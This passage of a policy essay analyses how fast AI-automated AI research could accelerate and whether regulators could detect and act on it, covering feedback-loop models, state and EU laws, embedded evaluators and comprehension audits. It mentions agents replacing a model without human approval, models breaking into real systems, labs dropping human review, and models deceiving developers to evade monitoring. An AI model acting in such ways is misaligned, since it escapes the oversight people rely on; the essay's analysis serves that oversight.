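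Cotra's extrapolation depends on the acceleration compounding, but METR has only about a year of evidence of faster progress, from one lab. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so others cannot check how thorough it was. Still, when experts have been wrong recently, they have underestimated progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has worked on these forecasts for years, had predicted that progress in 2026 would be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before.

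## How fast progress would be once AI does the research

The faster AI progresses, the less time people have to notice and correct a mistake. METR suspects that Anthropic disclosed its threshold almost four months late. If progress were ten times faster, the same delay would cover about three years of progress at the normal pace. People would still need about as long as they do now to investigate a fault, hold a hearing or pass a law.

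### A model of the feedback loop

Many estimates of this speed start from a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI does all the research and that the lab gets no more chips, so progress can speed up only through a software feedback loop. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and they improve the software further. But people and AI find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

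In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that, so progress keeps slowing. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and progress accelerates.

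Eth and Davidson summarise this contest in one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. They count any improvement as a doubling if it is worth as much as running twice as many AI researchers. The time each doubling takes follows in two steps:

1. If software doubles *r* times whenever total effort doubles, then one doubling of software multiplies total effort by 2^(1/*r*). The work needed for each doubling grows by the same factor.
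2. The AI workforce has meanwhile doubled, so it gets through the work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

At *r* = 2, for instance, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much work, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 0.71 times as long. The table starts from an assumed first doubling time of six months, roughly the pace Eth and Davidson estimated for human researchers in 2025.

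| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 per cent longer | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12 | 12 years 4 months |
| 1 | The same | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11 per cent shorter | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 3 years 2 months |
| 2 | 29 per cent shorter | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 1 year 8 months |

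When *r* is above 1, the time each doubling takes shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, about 20 months at *r* = 2 and 55 months at *r* = 1.2. This is not a prediction, because it assumes that *r* stays constant forever, and there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, however good the software.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) instead reduce *r* a little with each doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling. They place the ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. They base part of this estimate on a comparison with people. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning, and they assume that training such an AI would take about 10^28, or 10,000 times as many, which leaves a lot of room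 for improvement. They acknowledge that the rest of the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

The simple formula also exaggerates how quickly the pace changes. Davidson and Houlden multiply the exponent by about 0.3, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and because adding researchers does not add computing power for experiments. With this adjustment, each doubling takes only 3 per cent less time than the last at *r* = 1.2, and 5 per cent more at *r* = 0.8. Progress still accelerates only if *r* is above 1, but the initial speed matters much more.

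That starting speed could be high. Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that replaces each researcher with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labour. They calculate that this would make software progress about 15 times as fast as before, and they interpret surveys of AI researchers as implying 10 to 28 times. Their final median estimate is lower, at 8 times with a range of 2 to 32, because weaker AI will already have found many of the easy gains.

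A fizzle could therefore still be alarming. Eth and Davidson give the example of *r* = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. Regulators would have to deal with this rapid progress even if they were certain that *r* was below 1.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI did this for image recognition and found that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Similar work gave 0.8 for chess programs and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic problem. For language models, which are more relevant, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated 1.89, with a range of 1.07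 to 3.21.

These figures come from years when the number of chips was growing, and most of them count only efficiency. Davidson and Houlden adjust the image-recognition figure to fit a future in which AI does the research on a fixed set of chips:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces abler models, not just cheaper ones | 2.8 |
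| Models also improve after pretraining, for instance through better prompts and tools | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains by moving to larger sets of chips | 1.7 |
| Researchers will have used up more of the good ideas by the time AI takes over | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6. The adjustments, several of them rough judgements, affect the estimate much more than the data do. Without the last adjustment, the estimate would imply that progress clearly accelerates, but if that adjustment lowered the estimate slightly more, it would imply that progress slows down.

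Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating better AI researchers as equivalent to more of them. This would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion requires both that AI becomes cheaper to run fast enough, which supplies more AI labour, and that it learns to do new research tasks fast enough to keep work only people can do from holding back progress.

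The first condition is harder to meet. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the labs' staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an *r* of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. The corresponding figure for new tasks is 3.45. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence. In the model, people always do some of the tasks, so it cannot describe fully automated research.

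Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop already sustains itself. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. On that assumption, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. From engineers' reports, they estimate that the actual gain is around 9 per cent, and they think it has been rising.

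The loop would therefore fall short for now, but not by a safe margin. If *r* were 1.7, which is within the range for language models, instead of 1, the required gain would also be about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues published this in September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### Whether experiments would hold AI back

The main objection to a software explosion is that testing ideas takes computing power. If a lab added a million AI researchers but no chips, they would be left waiting for experimental results. How much this matters depends on how well research labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a lab can make up for scarce computing power with more research labour, for instance by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, extra labour helps less and less, until progress is limited by how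 many experiments the lab can run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the conditions for an explosion in software progress depend on whether this number is above or below 1. If it is below 1, software progress can explode only if each advance makes the next one easier to find. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If it is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as ideas do not become harder to find too quickly.

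The estimate is based on spending by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If labs responded by buying much more computing power per researcher, they could probably replace one with the other. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1.

But a modern experiment may need far more computing power than an old one, because researchers want to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, each experiment had become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, and the same data gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra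 experiments.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and the staff figures include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which makes the second estimate especially doubtful. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. The two figures may measure different things, but they show how little outsiders know about the labs' computing.

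Eth and Davidson think AI could work around a shortage of computing. More efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, and AI researchers could catch mistakes before a run and stop it once the result was clear. They could also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. But some methods behave differently at full scale, and Forethought treats the question as open. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity at exactly 1 as a compromise, without measuring it.

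Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence inconclusive. They propose that labs give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. Using AI agents in place of some of the people would make this cheaper. Labs could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would cost even less.

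### Amdahl's law

Computing power is one of several things that could hold research back. Under Amdahl's law, a general rule from computing, if a share *s* of the work stays at its old speed, the whole can never go more than 1/*s* times as fast as before. Narayanan's limit on how much engineers can gain from faster coding is one example, and the code-review bottleneck at Anthropic is another. Staff there also produced far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

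Suppose a change to the code takes seven hours to write and three to review. If AI writes it 20 times as fast, the total falls from 10 hours to 3.35, so the work goes about three times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the work would go only 3.3 times as fast. Any further gain has to come from faster review. This gives a lab in a hurry a strong reason to drop human review, as Model 7's lab did, but doing so removes a safeguard.

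The maximum speed-up also rises as AI takes over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of task AI can handle doubles, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. If people did 30 per cent of the work at first, they would do about 5 per cent after two doublings, and the maximum speed-up would rise from 3.3 times to about 20 times. The estimate relies on 96 timed test tasks completed by skilled people. It would be too optimistic if the remaining human work, such as choosing what to study, were hard for reasons largely unrelated to its length.

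### Delay and harder problems

It also takes time before a lab can use each improvement in its own research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds a model around this delay. Its reproduction number works much like *k* in Yudkowsky's account of Fermi's reactor, with the same threshold of 1. The number is the extra research productivity from each improvement, multiplied by the share that survives testing and deployment, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder.

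The delay between generations limits the speed of growth, as late neutrons do in the reactor. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and six months between generations, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per generation, or 2.25-fold a year, however much research the lab does in between. If a generation took two months, the limit would be about 11-fold a year. A waiting period for new models would lengthen the time between generations.

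Training time is a large part of the delay, but labs could shorten it. If better methods made training 30 times as efficient, a lab could cut its runs to a third of their length and still put ten times as much effective training into each model. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model of AI progress in which training runs had to shorten as progress sped up, and their results barely changed.

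In Burtsev's model, adding staff or chips speeds up progress but doesn't change whether improvements compound. A lab could therefore improve its models quickly without entering a runaway loop. It could also enter one while progress still looked ordinary, because growth is slow just above the threshold where improvements start to compound. The loop can stop on its own as research gets harder, then restart if a new idea makes progress easier. Burtsev's numerical scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, and nobody has measured a real lab's reproduction number, which determines whether improvements compound.

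Looking at one lab at a time could also be misleading. If two labs each had a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gained another 0.5 from the other's, through published research or staff who changed jobs, their combined number would be 1.2. Together their progress would sustain itself, even though each lab could truthfully report that its own loop did not.

### How much progress could fit into a year

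Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. They give a 40 per cent chance that three years of progress would fit into four months. They doubt that progress could be 30 times as fast without a radically new kind of AI.

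They measure these years by the recent pace of all AI progress, which comes from both more computing and better software. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), breaks that pace into three parts. Each year, chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on them, and algorithms need a third as much computing for the same result. Together these multiply to about 11-fold, which the report rounds down to 10. On these figures, software supplies a little under half of the growth, though Kaplan gives it a larger share. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI would have to more than double the pace of software progress to keep overall progress at its recent speed.

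Some forecasts are faster than this estimate and others are slower. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that the scenario *AI 2027* has ten years of progress happening in 13 months, and they give about a 20 per cent chance of anything faster. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold, which is only about two years of software progress at a threefold gain each year.

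Genewein and colleagues give no figure for how fast progress would be. They accept that growth could in principle speed up without limit, but say that obstacles in real systems usually slow it, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows when this would happen in automated AI research, because it has only just begun. Anthropic also thinks progress could stall if good judgement turns out to require a new kind of model, or if energy and chips run short. It considers this unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off so far.

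The range is too wide to plan around a single number. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They leave out growth in the number of chips, which would make progress faster, and they assume that nobody pauses to understand the results, check that they are safe or assess legal risks. That assumption describes a lab without effective rules, so governments can partly decide whether it holds.

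### The measurement that would help most

Tadepalli found that uncertainty about an explosion in the model came more from the rate of efficiency progress than from any other input. This rate is how quickly the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. Learning it would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the draws in the fastest fifth.

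Outsiders currently have to infer this rate from poor evidence. The price of reaching a given test score has fallen between 5-fold and 13-fold a year, but that includes the effects of cheaper chips and price competition. Tadepalli's main source removes the effect of cheaper hardware and estimates a 3.2-fold fall per year, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8. Pretraining loss is not a good substitute because it can also fall when a lab uses more computing. The labs could measure the rate directly by recording how much computing each new model needs to match an older one on the same tasks.

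To calculate *r*, Cunningham and colleagues would also need to know how fast research effort is growing, and staff numbers are no longer a good measure of it. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures on how much any lab spends on such use, so they could not include it in their estimate.

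Even a precise rate of efficiency progress would not settle how well AI labour can replace the computing needed for experiments, because Tadepalli's model leaves that computing out. A cap on research compute, like the one proposed in California, could help to answer this question, because labs under a cap would have more and more AI labour but little computing for experiments. Outsiders could then judge from the labs' efficiency gains, if the labs reported them.

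## Whether outsiders could see it start and the law could act in time

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published performance charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The public learned how much better Anthropic's internal models had become only because the company chose to publish these results.

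A released model attracts customers, independent tests and press coverage, but a lab can use a model internally for months without any of these. From outside, a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are serving customers or running experiments, and confidentiality agreements limit what staff can say. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a lab could automate its research internally and get far ahead before anyone else noticed.

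Outsiders have sometimes learned more from employees' posts than from official reports. In July, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, published a guide to the stages of AI adoption and wrote that Anthropic was on step 3 and "pushing toward 4". Bodkin and colleagues quote his summary of step 4: "The loop is fully closed and most agents are kicked off by Claude." People would set the direction and review only exceptions. Cherny was describing how teams write software, which is only part of AI research. Even so, regulators should not have to rely on social media posts to learn how much of this work a company has automated.

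### What existing laws reveal

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers companies' internal use of their AI models. It applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a "frontier model", meaning one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of any assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

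These summaries may reveal little about automated research. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company could conclude that its research agents pose no such risk and never mention how much of its research they do. The public also cannot request the summaries. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack lets officials share incident and whistleblower reports with legislators, the governor and the federal government, but does not list the internal-use summaries as something they may share.

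Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law lists involve harm that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

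Under these rules, the lab in the Model 7 example could let agents choose its experiments and divide up its chips without reporting an incident. It would have to publish a report on Model 7 only when it offered the model to outsiders. Even the switch from Model 7 to Model 8 without human approval would not count as an incident if nobody came to harm and neither model deceived the lab.

The penalties are also small. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while amending the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

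New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Like SB 53, it covers internal use but lacks the independent checks that Dean Ball wants. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. But the audits don't begin until 2028, and a lab could go through all six steps between audits.

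The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level, or of learning that it will, so officials may hear about a model before training ends. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and a lab could argue that this covers a model it keeps for its own researchers. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to describe how they have used a model to develop others, but they do this around the time of release, when the model may already have spent months helping to build its successor.

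The code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm. Fines under the Act can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. The EU can therefore threaten much larger fines than California, though its rules cover less of what labs do internally.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which legislating too early may entrench the wrong rules but waiting too long leaves people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and gives officials some means of checking them, which should produce evidence for later laws. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California still has to respond to RSI. RSI is the hardest case for this approach, because the evidence collected under the law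 may not show that RSI has begun.

### A threshold that the best models can avoid

Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is SB 53's threshold, which had seemed likely to cover the most capable models. Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so it covers much the same computing as the law's.

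If Model 7 took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, SB 53 would not require the lab to assess it, report incidents involving it or include it in the quarterly summaries, even if the law covered the lab because it had trained a larger model.

Kaplan's statement covers only "most" released models, so the strongest could be larger, and a reply to backslashN suggests that Claude Mythos and Fable probably are. The size of the three internal models remains unknown. Still, the statement shows that a model can advance the frontier without meeting the law's definition of a frontier model.

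Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Even with a lower threshold, the incident might not have been reportable. OpenAI's models broke into real systems, but nobody was hurt, and OpenAI could have argued that the models had not deceived it in the way the law describes.

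Anthropic supported a starting threshold of 10^26 operations while California was considering SB 53. Since June it has recommended 10^25, although McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks its training is more efficient. David Sacks objects that the lower threshold would impose costs on smaller developers and is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later makes the comparison with 10^27 look misleading for at least one leading lab. SB 53's revenue threshold already addresses most of the concern about small developers.

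Lowering the threshold would also help only temporarily. If the computing needed to train a model to the same level falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^25 a little over two years from now. If AI doubled the pace of that improvement, the same drop would take about one year. This is easier to manage in Europe, where the European Commission can change its threshold without a new law.

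OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits based on results instead of computing power. Labs would adopt common limits on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. A better training method would then bring a lab closer to the limit, whereas it can help a lab stay under a limit on computing power. But pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, and only the lab can measure it for an unreleased model.

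For automated research, regulating the company would make more sense than regulating the model. Once a company's revenue or research spending passed a certain level, the law could cover all the models it uses for AI research, whatever their size. Regulators can check spending in financial accounts, and a lab could not avoid the law by training models more efficiently.

### Putting evaluators inside the labs

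Even with a well-chosen threshold, regulators would depend on what companies report. An evaluator embedded in a company could check directly, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company will embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators will check safety practices, report incidents and track three measurements: how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people and software oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Together, these measurements cover most of the steps by which RSI could start.

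In the first results, Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, and at that level a person still approves the output. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work. These figures are far more useful to a regulator than the share of code that AI writes. But Anthropic produced them itself, and neither shows whether the person who approved the work understood it.

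No evaluator embedded under these plans had published findings by early December. The nearest precedent is METR's stay at Anthropic, where METR found that progress was faster than outsiders could have established from the company's public statements. But Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. An embedded evaluator's findings could also be redacted, so it might learn a great deal that it couldn't tell anyone.

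Evaluators who are given access therefore also need the right to send a full account to a regulator, even if the public gets a redacted one. The law should also protect evaluators who speak up. According to the California Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, so SB 53 probably would not protect an evaluator employed by another organisation.

Evaluators' independence is harder to secure. Few organisations can do this work, and they depend on access to a small number of frontier labs, so losing one would badly hurt an evaluator. Bodkin and colleagues doubt that organisations in this position can freely report failures. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning evaluators to labs, paying them from a levy on the industry, and moving them between labs every year or two. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations its own inspectors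 at power plants. A law would have to require labs to accept this arrangement, because otherwise they could ask the evaluators to leave.

### How a comprehension audit works

An evaluator with full access still has to decide what to look for. Comprehension audits, which test whether staff understand their own research, would give her a specific task. Bodkin and colleagues set out six stages:

1. **Onboarding.** Auditors learn the lab's systems and methods, as a newly hired engineer would.
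2. **Monitoring.** They follow code changes, experiments and the allocation of computing power. The lab alerts them before major decisions, such as starting a large training run or giving staff a new model.
3. **Selection.** They choose some pieces of research at random and others because the records suggest that people paid little attention.
4. **Audit.** They prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. Team members may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.
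5. **Response.** The team can appeal against the result to a review board. Any restrictions stay in place during the appeal.
6. **Review.** The board looks for trends across audits and checks that different auditors grade consistently.

The auditors ask what a change does, why the team designed it that way and how it could fail. They ask follow-up questions because someone who has rehearsed an answer may be unable to answer the second or third. Learning the answers the night before should not help, because the auditors want evidence that somebody understood the work when the team approved it.

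A team can pass, fail or pass conditionally, with a deadline for fixing a gap in a less important area. A single critical gap fails the team and pauses both internal use and public release. If the meeting does not happen in time, the work pauses as though the team had failed. When a key expert leaves the lab, colleagues who keep building on an important system have about two months to show that they understand it.

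If auditors chose projects at random and teams would fail on a quarter of them, 17 audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). If teams would fail on only 5 per cent, the same chance would require 90 audits. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding one badly understood project, unless something in the records points to it. Auditors might also miss a secret project, although it would be hard to hide if it used a lot of computing power.

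Some evidence from outside the labs suggests that reviewers are paying less attention to code. Bodkin and colleagues studied software projects that 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers, share publicly. By June 2026, reviewers were leaving 36 per cent as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had left on code in early 2024. For other changes the figure was 46 per cent, so AI is not the whole explanation, though some of those changes may have involved AI that the study could not detect. Review of the labs' private code may be different, and nobody outside the labs can check.

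These audits would slow a lab that had lost track of its own work, but they would not limit one whose researchers understood every experiment their agents ran, even if it was automating research faster than the government could respond. A regulator would need other measures for such a lab, such as the share of its work that AI leads.

### How far AI could advance while a law takes effect

Seeing RSI start is useful only if someone can act on it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacentre. He thought governments' first steps were at least a year behind.

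He also says Anthropic had not asked for stronger rules sooner because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. The company instead supported transparency laws to gather evidence. By June he thought there was enough evidence, and he proposed testing frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, with the power to block a release. That proposal focused on release, and he did not extend it to internal use until November.

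Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, for example, would start 18 months after it passed. Anthropic says the length of task that models can complete has recently doubled about every four months. If that continued, it would grow about 23-fold (2^(18/4)) during those 18 months. At METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months, it would grow about six-fold. The table applies the same calculation to shorter delays.

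| Delay | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days, the usual deadline for an incident report under SB 53 | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| 3 months, the usual gap between SB 53's internal-use summaries | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 9 months, from the signing of the RAISE Act to its start | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 18 months, from passage of the SAFE AI Act to most of its measures | 23 times | 6 times |

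As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose models start from 16-hour tasks, which is METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview. The faster rate then gives tasks of about 360 hours, or a little over two months of a person's work, and the slower rate gives about 95 hours. In both cases the model would succeed only half the time, and on tasks that are easy to score. Models' ability to choose what to study might improve much more slowly.

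The trend is also uncertain. Epoch AI found that the growth in task length sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. That would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, giving about 12-fold growth in 18 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. But *My picture of the present in AI* describes METR's original test as mostly saturated, which makes recent doubling times hard to measure. Whichever rate is right, officials would be applying the law to models far more capable than those its drafters knew.

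Congress would also need time to pass a bill. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing than before to regulate AI but warned that the process might not be quick. Six months of debate would bring the total delay to two years, enough for 64-fold growth at the faster rate.

States can move faster. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it. Lifland and colleagues report that SB 27 would apply less than four months after its introduction. Most new California laws take effect the following January, so a bill normally needs two-thirds of the votes in both houses to start that soon.

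In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls automated AI research a threat significant and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. It wants Congress to form a joint select committee, which draws members from both houses for one purpose. The committee could save time by drafting a single bill on a subject that several committees in each house might otherwise compete over, but only if Congress gave it that power and promised a prompt vote.

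Congress tried something similar in 2011. It gave a joint committee of 12 members about three months to agree on how to reduce the federal deficit, and guaranteed their bill a vote without amendments. The members failed to agree. Shortening the procedure with a joint committee cannot settle a dispute as basic as whether to slow AI down.

A law also needs officials who can apply it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, is the federal government's main group for testing AI models. FedScoop reported that the center had no formal authorisation from Congress, which would make it easier for an administration to shrink it or redirect its work. A draft bill would provide that authorisation and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends at least $84 million a year,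 as one of 23 preparations that do not depend on knowing when RSI will start. Congress could approve the money much sooner than a full system of regulation, and any later law would work better if the staff were already in place.

### The withdrawal order of June 2026

The executive branch can act in days. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government see their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not require licenses. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto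 AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this is a licensing system in practice.

Amodei's comparison with Treebeard therefore applies to Congress but not to the whole government. The models were back within 19 days, before most legislative committees could have arranged a hearing. If evaluators found that a lab had lost control of its research agents, a same-day order could matter more than a carefully written law that took effect 18 months later.

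Withdrawing a model from customers would do little to stop RSI. The lab's researchers could go on using it, and would have more chips because fewer would be serving customers. Export controls can apply inside a company, since giving controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States can count as an export. But those controls would depend more on a researcher's nationality than on what the model was doing.

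The secrecy around the testing framework is a more serious problem. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is justified, because details of what a model can break into would help attackers. But a lab cannot prepare to meet a standard it does not know, and the public cannot tell whether officials are treating a company harshly because its model is dangerous or because they dislike its owners. Amodei asked for protection against this kind of political favouritism in his June essay.

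Congress could keep the speed and remove much of the arbitrariness. It could let an agency immediately suspend a particular internal use of a model for up to 30 days. The agency would have to give the company its reasons at once, publish as much of them as it safely could, and convince a judge with evidence before extending the order. Most mistakes would then delay a company by a few weeks.

### Rules that start on a trigger

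Lawmakers could also avoid much of the delay by debating and passing a waiting period or a compute cap now. The rule would take effect only when a specified event happened, without another vote. The agency could hire staff and test its methods in the meantime. Amodei argued in June for something close to this, "laying the foundations" so that governments could respond faster to new dangers.

The 2011 budget law had a trigger of this kind. When the joint committee failed to reach a deal, spending cuts followed automatically. Congress postponed them by two months and later softened them, so a trigger does not bind future lawmakers. But if Congress does nothing now, the labs continue, whereas with a trigger in place the limits would start unless Congress voted to stop them.

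The hard part is choosing the event that starts the waiting period. The simplest choice is a lab's own announcement that it has crossed its threshold for automated research. The period would then have started on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic made its disclosure. But METR suspected that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold in July, and a lab would have a reason to wait longer or change the threshold again if it knew an announcement would slow it down. The law itself would need to define the event and let embedded evaluators report it directly to the agency.

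The measure could be the share of research that AI leads, for instance. Anthropic's figure was 26 per cent in August. A law might require closer inspection at 40 per cent and start a waiting period at 60. These numbers are arbitrary, and a lab could try to stay below them by having people lead more of the work in name only. Evaluators could catch some of this by asking those people to explain the work. Lawmakers might still choose the wrong measure, as Amodei feared in 2023, so the agency should be able to replace it after public notice. Replacing a measure would take months, but the staff, the evaluators' access and the power to impose limits would already exist.

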